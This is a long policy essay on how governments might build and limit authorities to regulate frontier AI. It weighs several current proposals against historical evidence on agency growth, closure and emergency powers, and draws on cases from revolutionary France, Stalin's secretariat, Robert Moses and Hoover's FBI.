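| Amodei | Block or reverse the release of a model after mandatory outside tests | Four named risks; safeguards against political favouritism | What those safeguards are; whether public or private bodies do the testing |
| Sunstein | Investigate, make rules, impose civil penalties, issue emergency orders | Court review; a general duty to weigh costs and benefits | Licensing; funding by industry; how long emergency orders last |
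| Hadfield and Ball | License private assessors, who choose how to meet public goals | Competition among assessors; elected politicians set the goals | How a government builds an office expert enough to judge the assessors |
| Winter and Bullock | Collect information, test models, hire experts, update definitions | No broad new emergency powers; light regulation for now | What evidence would justify stricter rules |

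Amodei's design gives officials the most direct control over a product. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations if their developers have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on research.

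Officials could block a model only if it posed a risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. This would answer much of Dwarkesh Patel's worry about vague labels, since criticism of a president's tariffs fits none of the four categories. Automated research is the loosest category, because any good programming model speeds up AI research to some extent. An official who wanted a pretext would probably start there.

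A closed list also goes out of date. Amodei writes that Anthropic's own voluntary rules repeatedly had this problem. He thinks a company following a fixed list of safety requirements could easily end up putting 95% of its compliance effort into things that hardly matter, while missing some of the biggest risks. A statute is also much harder to change than a company's own rules. Amodei wants governments to be ready for stricter measures because he expects that AI may soon become dangerous enough to need them, but he does not say who would decide when that point had been reached.

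Amodei also runs Anthropic, which the law would regulate and which has promised substantial money to promote its proposal. A company that already tests its models for these risks would have lower new costs than a rival that does not, and it might influence the standards for everyone. But the size thresholds would spare most start-ups, and a hostile administration could use the new power against Anthropic's own models. His position is a good reason to examine who would write the tests, but it does not show that the proposal is wrong. Amodei writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI, and he suggests further checks on both, including a right to AI advice for people facing government action.

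Sunstein's commission would have broader powers than Amodei's design, though Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models. He prefers five members to a single head because a group deliberates more. He would like the commission to be independent, but he thinks the Supreme Court has probably made that impossible. Instead, a president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though no court would enforce the promise.

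The emergency power needs the most work. Sunstein would allow orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", which would "probably" be subject to court review. He sets no expiry date for these orders, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would end emergency changes after 30 days unless the governing council approved them. Sunstein's suggestion that AI companies might pay for the commission would also need care, because Congress would lose some of the control it gets from voting on a budget each year.

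Hadfield separates questions for voters from questions for specialists. Ball illustrates the difference with Anthropic's Fable model, a commercial version of Mythos. When Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, it secretly made the model's answers worse for some users doing AI research, then reversed the policy after complaints. Ball thinks ordinary politics can decide whether that policy was fair. Judging the danger when someone finds a way around a model's safeguards takes technical knowledge, and he would leave that to private assessors.

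Competition among assessors stops any one of them from controlling the industry, but it can also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose which credit rating agencies to pay to rate their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. A public authority would have to detect and remove lenient assessors, and Winter and Bullock point out that both Hadfield's design and Ball's rely on a highly competent public office to do this. That office could be small and still very powerful, like the sixty-person agency in the earlier example that licenses private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) questioned the need for private assessors while there are only about five frontier developers, since a government team might be faster and more independent.

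A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, would put a version of private governance into federal law by having licensed organisations assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk using California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. It grew out of a broader June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft required audits every six months and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would also have given the federal testing centre a statutory basis and $100 million a year, about ten times its present funding.

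The draft's audit duties and its freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models would both lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Because the two provisions share a deadline, companies that want to keep the freeze and campaigners who want to keep the audits could trade support to renew the whole package, and neither half would get much scrutiny. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing in September. After the November elections, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models, but described their scope and timing as uncertain.

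Winter and Bullock would start with measures that place little burden on companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would also protect whistleblowers, pay for better security standards and recruit many more experts. They left out a large expansion of emergency powers because earlier writing had largely convinced them of the danger that governments could use control of advanced AI to concentrate power. Their example is the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

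Winter and Bullock want an agency to decide which models its rules cover by defining frontier models and updating the definition regularly. A California bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Winter and Bullock accept that letting an agency change the definition is less democratic than a legislative vote on each change. To limit that loss, they would narrow what the agency may decide and strengthen political oversight.

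A limit written into law can also depend on things outside the law's text, such as staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology described a framework in which the federal testing centre must evaluate every frontier model before release but cannot block one. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead with the release. The deadline protects companies from slow officials, but a president or Congress could use it to weaken the testing by cutting the centre's staff, without amending the law.

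### Dividing authority among institutions

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose spreading authority across several institutions, an approach they borrow from American federalism. They treat some AI systems as a fourth holder of power in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. Central bodies would handle dangers to the whole system, and could demand evidence and keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing. Local communities could refuse the use of an AI system in their area, and public, private and open-source developers would compete.

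This arrangement suits AI systems that people encounter in a particular place, such as software that allocates housing. It would do less against a model that helps build a biological weapon, because a town that refuses to use the model is still exposed to people who use it elsewhere. The central bodies would have to handle most of the work on dangers of that kind.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would let authority move between the centre and local bodies as conditions change, including "temporary centralization" when AI advances quickly. Because emergency powers tend to become permanent, they recommend expiry dates and independent boards that can revoke those powers. But they leave the measurements that would trigger a change to later work, and do not settle who would declare the danger over. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. To prevent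 this, they propose small central bodies with high authority, which raises Tucker's original problem again.

### Power improvised in a crisis

These authors all argue for acting early, though they give the argument different weight. A government that has prepared no institution will still act when an AI model frightens it. It will use whatever powers it already has, and those may have fewer limits than the powers in a planned law. Winter and Bullock compare such a government to a student who stays up all night before an exam. Sunstein would rather write explicit emergency powers into the statute than rely on an exception in general administrative law.

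Ball's example is Anthropic's model Fable, which the company released with strict safeguards after Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed mandatory licensing. A few days later, officials learned that someone had bypassed some of the safeguards, and they demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. When it did not, the government used export controls to bar access for anyone who was not a "U.S. person". Anthropic could not check its users' status, so it had to withdraw Fable and Mythos for everybody. Ball complained that he had no published policy to analyse, and that outsiders could not tell who had made the decision or how serious the flaw was.

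He contrasts this with the Food and Drug Administration, though he does not want to copy it for AI. The FDA's statute lists the grounds on which it may refuse a drug. The agency must explain a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Anthropic had no comparable procedure, although the government's decision had much the same effect as refusing it a licence.

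The episode is good evidence that governments improvise, but weaker evidence that a new authority would have stopped them. One reader of Ball's essay thought officials might well have tested the model, approved it, and still acted against Anthropic once somebody found a flaw. Export controls would also remain available after Congress created an AI commission. If a new law adds a carefully limited power but leaves older ones in place, an official who dislikes the new procedure can use an old one instead. Amodei's essay and Sunstein's notes do not discuss this problem, which Congress could address by making the new procedure the only lawful way to block an American model on safety grounds, with a narrow exception for sales to hostile governments.

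### Whether preparation causes growth

The main objection to preparing an authority is that it creates the body that might later grow too powerful. Winter and Bullock want governments to employ more experts than their current work requires, so that enough are ready in an emergency. In quiet years those experts will look for something useful to do, and Winter and Bullock acknowledge the danger that officials who have a hammer will "hallucinate nails". They reply that testing and reporting are much harder to abuse than a power to ban, and that elected politicians can supervise the officials. Their reply is right about immediate abuse, but Weber thought officials became hard to replace because of their knowledge, which is what Winter and Bullock want governments to accumulate. Their argument against early regulation, that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, also applies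 to a new office.

Tucker describes this kind of growth in central banking under the heading "one function leads to another". A central bank that lends to banks in a crisis needs to know which of them are sound. It then wants a say in how much capital they hold and how well they are supervised. An AI testing office could expand similarly, from testing finished models to inspecting how companies train them, and then to setting the companies' security rules.

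Withholding the formal powers might not prevent this. Tucker notes that the central banks of Japan and Germany took on such roles in practice without having them in law, which made it harder to hold them accountable. He proposes writing each function into the statute with its own goal and limits. This would give officials a clearer mandate, but also a stronger legal position from which to defend it.

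How much the objection matters depends largely on how likely a crisis is. Suppose a serious AI crisis within ten years would carry a 5% chance of domination if powers had to be improvised, and a 2% chance if an authority with limits already existed. Suppose also that this authority would have a 1% chance of growing into domination if no crisis came. If the chance of a crisis is 50%, preparing the authority in advance cuts the total risk of domination from 2.5% to 1.5%. If the chance is 10%, preparing raises the risk from 0.5% to 1.1%. The risks are equal when the chance of a crisis is 25%. This counts only domination, so any catastrophe the authority prevented would strengthen the case for preparing.

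## How often administrative bodies grow, shrink and end

The probabilities in that example are invented, and nobody has a data set showing how often agencies have come to dominate the people under them. Researchers have measured simpler things, such as how many agencies close, how much they spend and how long emergency powers stay in force. These measurements test the common belief that an administrative body, once created, lasts forever and keeps growing.

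### American agencies

*Are Government Organizations Immortal* (Kaufman, 1976) found that of 175 bureaus in American executive departments in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that of 426 agencies the federal government created after 1945, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

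Both results can be right, because the two men counted different agencies. Suppose a country has 100 agencies, and 15 of them close over the next fifty years. In the same period it creates 200 more, of which 120 close. Someone who counts only the original agencies will find that 85% survived, even though 60% of the new ones closed. The country ends up with 165 agencies, so the total can grow by nearly two-thirds even when most new agencies close.

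Kaufman started with bureaus that had already survived until 1923. He missed any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, which excludes many of the agencies most likely to be short-lived. He also left out independent agencies, which may be easier to abolish than bureaus inside a cabinet department. Lewis avoided these problems, but his data start in 1946, so neither study includes the wartime Office of Price Administration.

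The gap is still very large when both results are expressed as yearly rates. About one in 300 of Kaufman's old bureaus ended each year, compared with almost one in 25 of Lewis's newer agencies. A new AI authority would be more like Lewis's agencies, at least in its early decades.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even when some of its staff and work continued elsewhere, but not if it only changed its name or moved intact into a larger agency. For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has assigned it. His count is therefore good evidence that politicians can break up an organisation, but much weaker evidence that they take power back from the government as a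 whole.

Politics strongly affected which agencies closed. In any given year, an agency was about 67% more likely to end if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. The yearly risk more than tripled if one party had controlled both the White House and Congress when the agency was created and the other party now controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

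By this measure, the Super Intelligence Force would be fairly easy to abolish because a president set it up on his own authority. A statute would protect the agency that Sanders and Casar propose, but if Democrats passed it alone, the agency would be in danger as soon as Republicans won both branches. Its designers could try to insulate it from the president. Lewis found in a later book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), that insulated agencies lasted longer, so protecting an agency's leaders from removal may make the agency harder to close as well as harder for a president to control.

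Closures may not remove the worst agencies. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed, although ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), by Carpenter and Lewis, puts more weight on what politicians learn about an agency. In its model, they close an agency only after seeing how it works, so the risk of closure does not simply fall as the agency gets older. The model also implies that, if closing an agency costs money, politicians close fewer of them when the deficit is high.

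Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations die and found the highest average rates in the American federal government, although Glor had expected them among private firms. Studies of firms and agencies define death differently, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that federal agencies often end.

### International organisations

Barnett and Finnemore wrote in 1999 that international organisations can keep producing bad results without anyone dismantling them. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examines how long such bodies last. It covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had died, at an average age of 23.

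Of the dead organisations, 61 had a formal successor and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by another body. Nearly half therefore had a clear successor of some kind, as when the United Nations took over functions from the League of Nations. Member states dissolved 58 organisations, and 48 faded away without a formal end. Only four died because their founding treaty expired. Governments seldom give international organisations a fixed term, so there are few cases from which to judge how well a sunset clause would work.

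Wars strongly affected when organisations died. Eight died between 1910 and 1919, 19% of those that then existed. The European commission that controlled navigation on the lower Danube, one of the most powerful bodies in the data, had its own ships, police and courts. It lasted from 1856 until 1939, when growing Russian power in eastern Europe undermined Western control of the river. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What Kills International Organizations*, also treats outside shocks as a leading cause of death. A high death rate should therefore not reassure people who live under a powerful international body if it would take a war to end it.

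The 39% figure is probably too high for an international AI authority. Organisations with worldwide membership lasted longer than regional ones, and technical and scientific bodies were less likely to die than other kinds. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and finds a much lower death rate among major bodies than minor ones. An authority that inspected data centres around the world would probably be technical, global and major. But if its main purpose were to stop a military race, it might resemble the security organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, which died more often than average.

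An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. A zombie still holds meetings but makes little progress towards its goals. Gray estimated how much member countries would trade with each other from factors such as their wealth and the distance between them. She classed an organisation as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than estimated.

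| Count | What it covers | What counts as an ending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 bureaus in US executive departments, 1923 to 1973 | The bureau no longer exists as a distinct unit | 27 ended (15%) |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and functions together | 251 ended (59%) |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 intergovernmental organisations founded from 1815 to 2005, followed to 2015 | Expiry, dissolution, replacement, merger, or ten years without activity | 218 ended (39%) |
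| Gray | 70 international economic organisations, 1948 to 2013 | Missing from the standard yearbook, or listed there as inactive | About 10% dead and 38% zombies |

Gray's trade test can misjudge an organisation that has changed its purpose. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what many people consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. This is a clear case of mission creep, though it seems to have been useful. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray added "change" as a separate category alongside life, stagnation and decline.

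Inactive bodies sometimes revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, did not meet in full for eighteen years and then met again in 2012. If an AI authority went dormant but kept its legal powers, a later government could start using them without new approval from a legislature.

### Spending and budgets

Federal spending in the United States rose from just under 10% of national output in 1940 to above 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. That is a small ratchet at most, and some of the net increase might have happened without the war. The economist Randall Holcombe tested federal spending for ratchets in 1993 and concluded that they do not explain most of its growth in the twentieth century. Robert Higgs, whose ratchet theory Holcombe was testing, distrusted spending as a measure because an order to ration petrol costs the Treasury very little. Holcombe's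 result is therefore evidence against a ratchet in the budget, but it does not settle whether there is one in legal authority.

Tests of Niskanen's theory that officials seek larger budgets have given it mixed support. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection of studies edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, found that officials do usually ask for more money, but it found much weaker evidence that they get it or benefit personally when they do. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that federal employees in fast-growing agencies earned hardly any more than those elsewhere, which removes one of the reasons Niskanen gave for wanting growth. In 2002 Julie Dolan found that senior federal executives preferred lower spending than the general public did in most areas.

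These findings make it unlikely that every AI office will seek the largest budget it can get. An office that does not might still be harmful, since the officials Wilson described wanted autonomy and those Dunleavy described preferred a small unit close to ministers.

### Rules and delegated authority

Omar Al-Ubaydli and Patrick McLaughlin tried to measure authority more directly by building RegData, a database that counts words and phrases such as "shall", "must" and "may not" in American federal regulations. The total rose from roughly 400,000 in 1970 to more than a million by the late 2010s, even though the federal government employed a little over two million civilians outside the Postal Service at both ends of that period.

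The method treats every "must" alike, whether it concerns a nuclear reactor or the width of a margin. It also counts rules that bind officials, so a requirement that an agency "shall publish its reasons within thirty days" adds to the total even though it reduces the agency's discretion. A short regulation forbidding any "unsafe" AI model would hardly change the count but would give officials very wide discretion. Governments can also reverse this growth. British Columbia counted its regulatory requirements in 2001 and cut them by more than a third within about three years.

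*Measuring International Authority* (2017), by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and several colleagues, measures the formal authority of 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. It separates delegation from pooling. States delegate authority when they let a secretariat or court do work such as drafting proposals or settling disputes. They pool authority when they give up their vetoes and agree to be bound by votes they might lose. Delegation rose substantially over the period, especially after the Cold War, and pooling rose less.

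Delegation and pooling can differ widely within one organisation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would delegate a good deal of authority to its Technical Body, but the United States and China would pool almost none, because each keeps a veto.

A body can also have more formal authority than it is able to use. Debre (2022) points out in *Are international organisations in decline* that the staff of international organisations has not always grown with their mandates. An organisation that scores highly in Hooghe and Marks's data could therefore be one of Gray's zombies.

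### National emergencies

Emergency declarations come closest to a direct count of powers that outlast a crisis. Under American law, a president who declares a national emergency gains access to powers in many other statutes, and the declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 emergencies in force on 1 February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*). Little (2025), writing for History.com, put the number at around 40 when Trump began his second term in January 2025.

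The oldest national emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency ever since. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, dated 24 June 2026, lists 33 emergencies declared from November 1979 to 14 September 2001. Of these, 23 have ended, one from 1980 seems never to have been either ended or renewed, and nine are still in force, all more than 24 years old.

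Most of these emergencies ended, but at least five of the 23 gave way directly to a new emergency on much the same subject. For example, presidents declared six separate emergencies between 1983 and 2001 to keep export regulations in force, and the last is still in effect.

A long-lived emergency can be narrow in scope. Seven of the nine long-lived emergencies rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use mainly for sanctions against foreign governments, companies and individuals. Most Americans never encounter these sanctions, though the people affected may have little chance to contest them.

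In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) counted emergency orders that do not rely on that act. Trump issued about as many in the first year of his second term as any earlier president had in a full four or eight years. The count covers executive orders and proclamations containing the word "emergency", so it omits emergency action by agencies and treats minor orders the same as major ones. Diamond also describes an energy emergency that seems to have little to do with a crisis. Trump declared it on his first day back in office, citing a shortage of supply, and renewed it a year later while his administration was obstructing wind power.

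### Small bodies and inherited powers

Some of the most important changes in who controls AI would not show up in any of these counts, because a body can gain power without growing. Executive Order 14409 made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models are covered. The number of agencies stayed the same, and the extra spending was tiny compared with the agency's budget.

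The closure of an agency can be just as misleading. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, but two new agencies took over its regulatory work and its research. A count would include one closure and two creations, but not the most important change, that the officials who promoted nuclear power no longer regulated it.

Closing a body can increase administrative power. Lewis's 251 endings include the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 for independent advice on science and technology and closed in 1995 to save money. The closure left legislators more dependent on agencies and companies for technical advice.

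## When administrative power became domination, and when it was undone

Five histories help show how an agency came to control people's lives and who eventually stopped it, which counts of agencies do not show. The French Committee of Public Safety, Stalin's post of general secretary, Robert Moses's public authorities in New York, J. Edgar Hoover's FBI and the US Atomic Energy Commission all began with a limited job and gained much more control than their founders had planned.

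The cases in this section cannot show how often administrative power grows, because historians remember them for having grown. Suppose a country has 1,000 agencies, 400 of which work largely in secret. Eight of the secretive agencies (2%) come to dominate people, as do two of the other 600 (0.3%). Secretive agencies are therefore six times as likely to dominate people, but 98% of them do not. Someone who studies only the ten agencies that did will find secrecy in 80% of them and may mistakenly conclude that secretive agencies usually go wrong.

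The five cases are more useful for comparing how concentrations of power end, because some lasted much longer than others and they ended in different ways.

### A committee with a one-month term

In the spring of 1793 the French Republic was at war with much of Europe, and it had executed its king without creating a new executive. On 6 April the National Convention, an elected assembly, set up the Committee of Public Safety to supervise the ministers. The founding decree, translated in Alpha History's *The Committee of Public Safety is formed (1793)*, contains many of the limits a careful drafter would want today. The Committee had nine members and would lapse after one month. It had to report to the Convention in writing every week. It could suspend a minister's order only if it told the Convention at once, and it could issue arrest warrants only against officials of the executive. However,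 it met in secret and had a fund for secret expenses.

The monthly vote worked at first. On 10 July the Convention dropped Georges Danton, the Committee's leading member, along with several of his colleagues. Maximilien Robespierre joined later that month. After that the renewals became a formality. Archontology's *France* lists no new members between 6 September 1793 and 31 July 1794, although the Committee's term came up for renewal every month.

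By then, voting against the Committee had become dangerous. Mathiez's *La réaction thermidorienne* (1928) traces this to decrees of July and October 1793 that allowed the Committee and its partner, the Committee of General Security, to arrest deputies without a hearing before the Convention. On 14 September, the Committee also gained the power to appoint deputies to other committees (Mark, *Committee of Public Safety*). A decree of 10 October placed ministers, generals and all other official bodies under the Committee's supervision and declared the government "revolutionary until the peace" (Alpha History, *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)*). The Committee still had a one-month term, but the emergency that justified renewing it no longer had a fixed end date. In December, the Committee gained control over local officials.

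Most of the Committee of Public Safety's work was ordinary war administration. Peter McPhee's *Committee of Public Safety* reports that it issued 608 decrees in a single month in the early summer of 1794. At least 427 of them concerned supplies, munitions or the armed forces, and Robespierre wrote only 14. The Committee helped to raise an army of nearly a million men, which probably saved the Republic. It also directed the Terror. There were 1,251 executions in Paris between March 1793 and 10 June 1794, when a new law greatly widened the definition of a counter-revolutionary, and 1,376 more in the next six weeks. The victory at Fleurus on 26 June removed the threat of foreign armies, so the killing was at its worst just as the reason for the Committee's powers was disappearing.

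On 26 July Robespierre threatened deputies without naming them, which gave all his opponents a reason to act together. The Convention ordered his arrest the next day, and he died on the guillotine the day after. The other members of the Committee expected to carry on. On 29 July they proposed three names for the empty seats, but the deputies refused the list, though nobody had debated such a list for almost a year. Instead, they decided that a quarter of every committee must leave each month and stay out for at least a month.

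Two days later the Convention took back the power to arrest its members. In the printed record, *Décret rapportant celui par lequel les comités de salut public* (Bentabole, 1985), the deputy Pierre-Louis Bentabole asked who could have spoken his mind when he was sure to be arrested on the spot. On 24 August the Convention divided supervision of the twelve executive commissions, which did the work of ministries, among its committees. Joseph Cambon, who proposed the plan, reminded the deputies that the Committee of Public Safety had never controlled the Finance Committee. Once somebody had broken the fear that protected the Committee of Public Safety's supremacy, dismantling it took four weeks.

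Mathiez admired Robespierre and despised the men who overthrew him, so his account of their motives needs some caution. But he identified a real problem with their reform. More than forty deputies joined the Committee over the next fifteen months, and each had to leave about when he had learned the job. Mathiez thought this left the permanent officials to run things. An AI authority whose board members rotated every few months would have the same problem with its staff.

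### The general secretary's appointments

Palmer, in *Twelve Who Ruled*, saw the Committee of Public Safety as a prototype of modern dictatorships. Stalin's dictatorship lasted about twenty-five years longer than the Committee's and grew out of a more routine administrative post. Archontology's *USSR* says the Bolshevik party created its secretariat for "purely technical tasks". On 3 April 1922, the Central Committee chose Stalin as the first general secretary. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* reprints *Pravda*'s brief notice of the decision and describes the purposes of the post as tidying up administration, supervising personnel and making sure that local officials carried out decisions.

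Much of the party's administrative machinery existed before Stalin's appointment. The secretariat's staff had grown from about 30 in 1919 to about 600 in 1921. In March 1921 the party also banned organised factions, so members who objected to a secretary could no longer campaign together against him.

The secretariat assigned roughly 10,000 party members to jobs across the country in the year before the party congress of April 1923. The American historian Robert Daniels called the result a "circular flow of power". The secretariat recommended provincial secretaries, who influenced the choice of delegates to the party congress. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which confirmed the general secretary. Michels had found German socialist leaders nominating one another, but a German who disliked them could join a different party, while Soviet Russia had no other legal party.

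One weakness of this explanation is that ten thousand appointments a year, or more than 27 a day, is far too many for Stalin to have chosen each person for loyalty. Some historians who worked in the Soviet archives after 1991 put more weight on a bargain in which provincial secretaries supported Stalin because his office could protect them from constant challenges by local rivals. In both explanations, Stalin's power came from deciding who kept their jobs.

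Several people could have stopped Stalin early. In December 1922 Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated a note warning that Stalin had gathered "unlimited authority", and in January he suggested moving Stalin to another post. The party's leaders considered the notes in May 1924, after Lenin's death, and kept Stalin. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev defended him because they were more afraid of Leon Trotsky. Stalin then defeated his rivals one at a time, unlike Robespierre, who had frightened all his opponents in a single afternoon. Trotsky lost control of the army in 1925, Zinoviev and Kamenev left the leadership in 1926, and Nikolai Bukharin followed in 1929.

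Control of appointments won Stalin his votes, but it does not fully explain the killings that followed. In 1934 a party congress full of officials who had risen under him elected 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee. According to Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 speech, 98 of them were later arrested and shot. The secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Stalin would have had less reason to kill so many officials who owed him their posts if his power over appointments had given him secure control.

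Stalin stayed in power until he died in March 1953. In October 1964 the Central Committee dismissed Khrushchev, who held essentially the same office and had promoted many of the people who voted him out. By then Soviet leaders had stopped executing defeated rivals, which suggests that Stalin's killings had done much to keep him in power. The party could again dismiss its leader, but ordinary citizens still had no lawful way to remove the party from power.

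### Bonds and bridges in New York

Robert Moses held power in New York for more than thirty years without winning an election. He ran once, for governor in 1934, and lost badly. His main instrument was the public authority, a government corporation that borrows money to build something and repays the debt by charging the people who use what it built.

In 1933 New York State created a three-member authority to build the Triborough Bridge. According to NYC Municipal Archives' *Triborough Bridge*, the tolls were supposed to stop once they had covered the cost. This was a kind of sunset clause, since an authority that had repaid its debts would have little left to do. Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* (1974) describes how Robert Moses, who ran the authority, got round it by drafting changes to the law that let the authority sell new bonds to replace old ones and to pay for other projects. An authority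 that owes $50 million and repays $5 million a year is free of debt after ten years, but it can put off that date indefinitely if it keeps borrowing.

The bonds also protected his powers. Each was a contract with investors, and Moses wrote the authority's powers into it. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so the legislature could not easily take those powers back while any of the bonds were outstanding. Moses (1955) urged the governor by telegram to support bills that would let commercial banks underwrite such bonds. He wanted cheaper finance, but the change would also have given more banks an interest in leaving the authorities alone.

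Other officials did sometimes stop Moses. Mayor Fiorello La Guardia refused to give him a seat on a new tunnel authority, and Moses failed to block the law creating it, according to 99% Invisible's *The Power Broker #7*, a discussion of Caro's book. In 1939 the War Department rejected his plan for a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan, and the city built a tunnel there instead. Moses gained control of the tunnel authority anyway when it merged with his own in 1946. City Journal has questioned Caro's claim that no mayor or governor dared to oppose him, and much of his money did come from programmes designed in Washington.

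Newspapers did little to restrain Robert Moses for years because they liked what he built. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (Ballon and Jackson, 2015) found that the press and public admired him through the 1930s and 1940s. His reputation sank in the 1950s, when Interstate highways, urban renewal and public housing destroyed neighbourhoods. Caro estimated that his highways alone displaced 250,000 people. Tenants in the path of a highway could vote for a different mayor or go to court, but neither was likely to save their building.

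Moses often got his way by threatening to resign, a tactic that Michels had noticed among party leaders. In 1962 Governor Nelson Rockefeller accepted his resignation, and Moses lost his state posts. Six years later the state merged Triborough into a new transport authority and gave him a consultant's job. The bondholders could have fought the merger for years, but their trustee, the Chase Manhattan Bank, sued and then settled. The bank's president was the governor's brother. The merger ended Moses's control, but the state kept the powers he had assembled. Drivers still pay the toll, and the surplus now helps to fund subways and buses.

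### Political files at the FBI

Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone made J. Edgar Hoover head of the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, in 1924. Part of Hoover's job was to end political spying, and Stone told the Bureau to investigate only violations of federal law. In 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt privately asked Hoover for information about communists and fascists. Congress did not vote on that request, but the Bureau relied on it and later presidential directives for decades.

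The fullest evidence comes from a Senate inquiry that Frank Church led in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* reported that FBI headquarters held more than 480,000 files from investigations of "subversion" and another 33,000 on "extremism". Between 1955 and 1975 the Bureau carried out 740,000 investigations of subversion and 190,000 of extremism, an average of 46,500 a year in total. It collected information on Martin Luther King, the women's movement, churches opposed to the Vietnam War and conservative Christian groups, among others.

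From 1956 the FBI also tried to disrupt some of these groups through operations called COINTELPRO. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people sacked, and in 1964 mailed King a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists five targeted groups and has a section headed "Labels Without Meaning". Officials stretched the "black nationalist" label, for example, to include King's organisation, which preached non-violence and integration. Critics fear that "catastrophic risk" could be stretched in roughly the same way.

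Hoover had no removal protection, so any of the eight presidents he served could have dismissed him. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement. Presidents found his political information useful, and many politicians feared the information he held about them. He kept "official and confidential" files in his own office, and the Church Committee published papers from the FBI's later inquiry into what had happened to his files. Hoover's independence could also restrain a president. The Church Committee noted at its hearings that FBI intelligence officers had helped draw up the Huston plan of 1970, which proposed wider spying on Americans. But Hoover objected to the plan, and President Nixon withdrew his approval.

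Activists exposed COINTELPRO before Congress did. In March 1971 they broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they took to newspapers. Hoover ended the programme the next month and died in 1972. EBSCO credits Freedom of Information Act lawsuits in 1973 and 1974 with getting some of the programme's files published, which helped to bring about the congressional inquiries. The executive still resisted scrutiny. In 1976 the GAO, the auditor of Congress, reported that the attorney general had refused it proper access to investigative files, although the law clearly allowed the audit. According to HeinOnline (2026), the FBI dismissed the Church Committee's findings as "editorialized".

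The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* follow FBI policy from 1936, but the staff had read the relevant parts of the Bureau's manual only back to 1960. The early steps, when refusing would have been easiest, are therefore less well documented than the later abuses.

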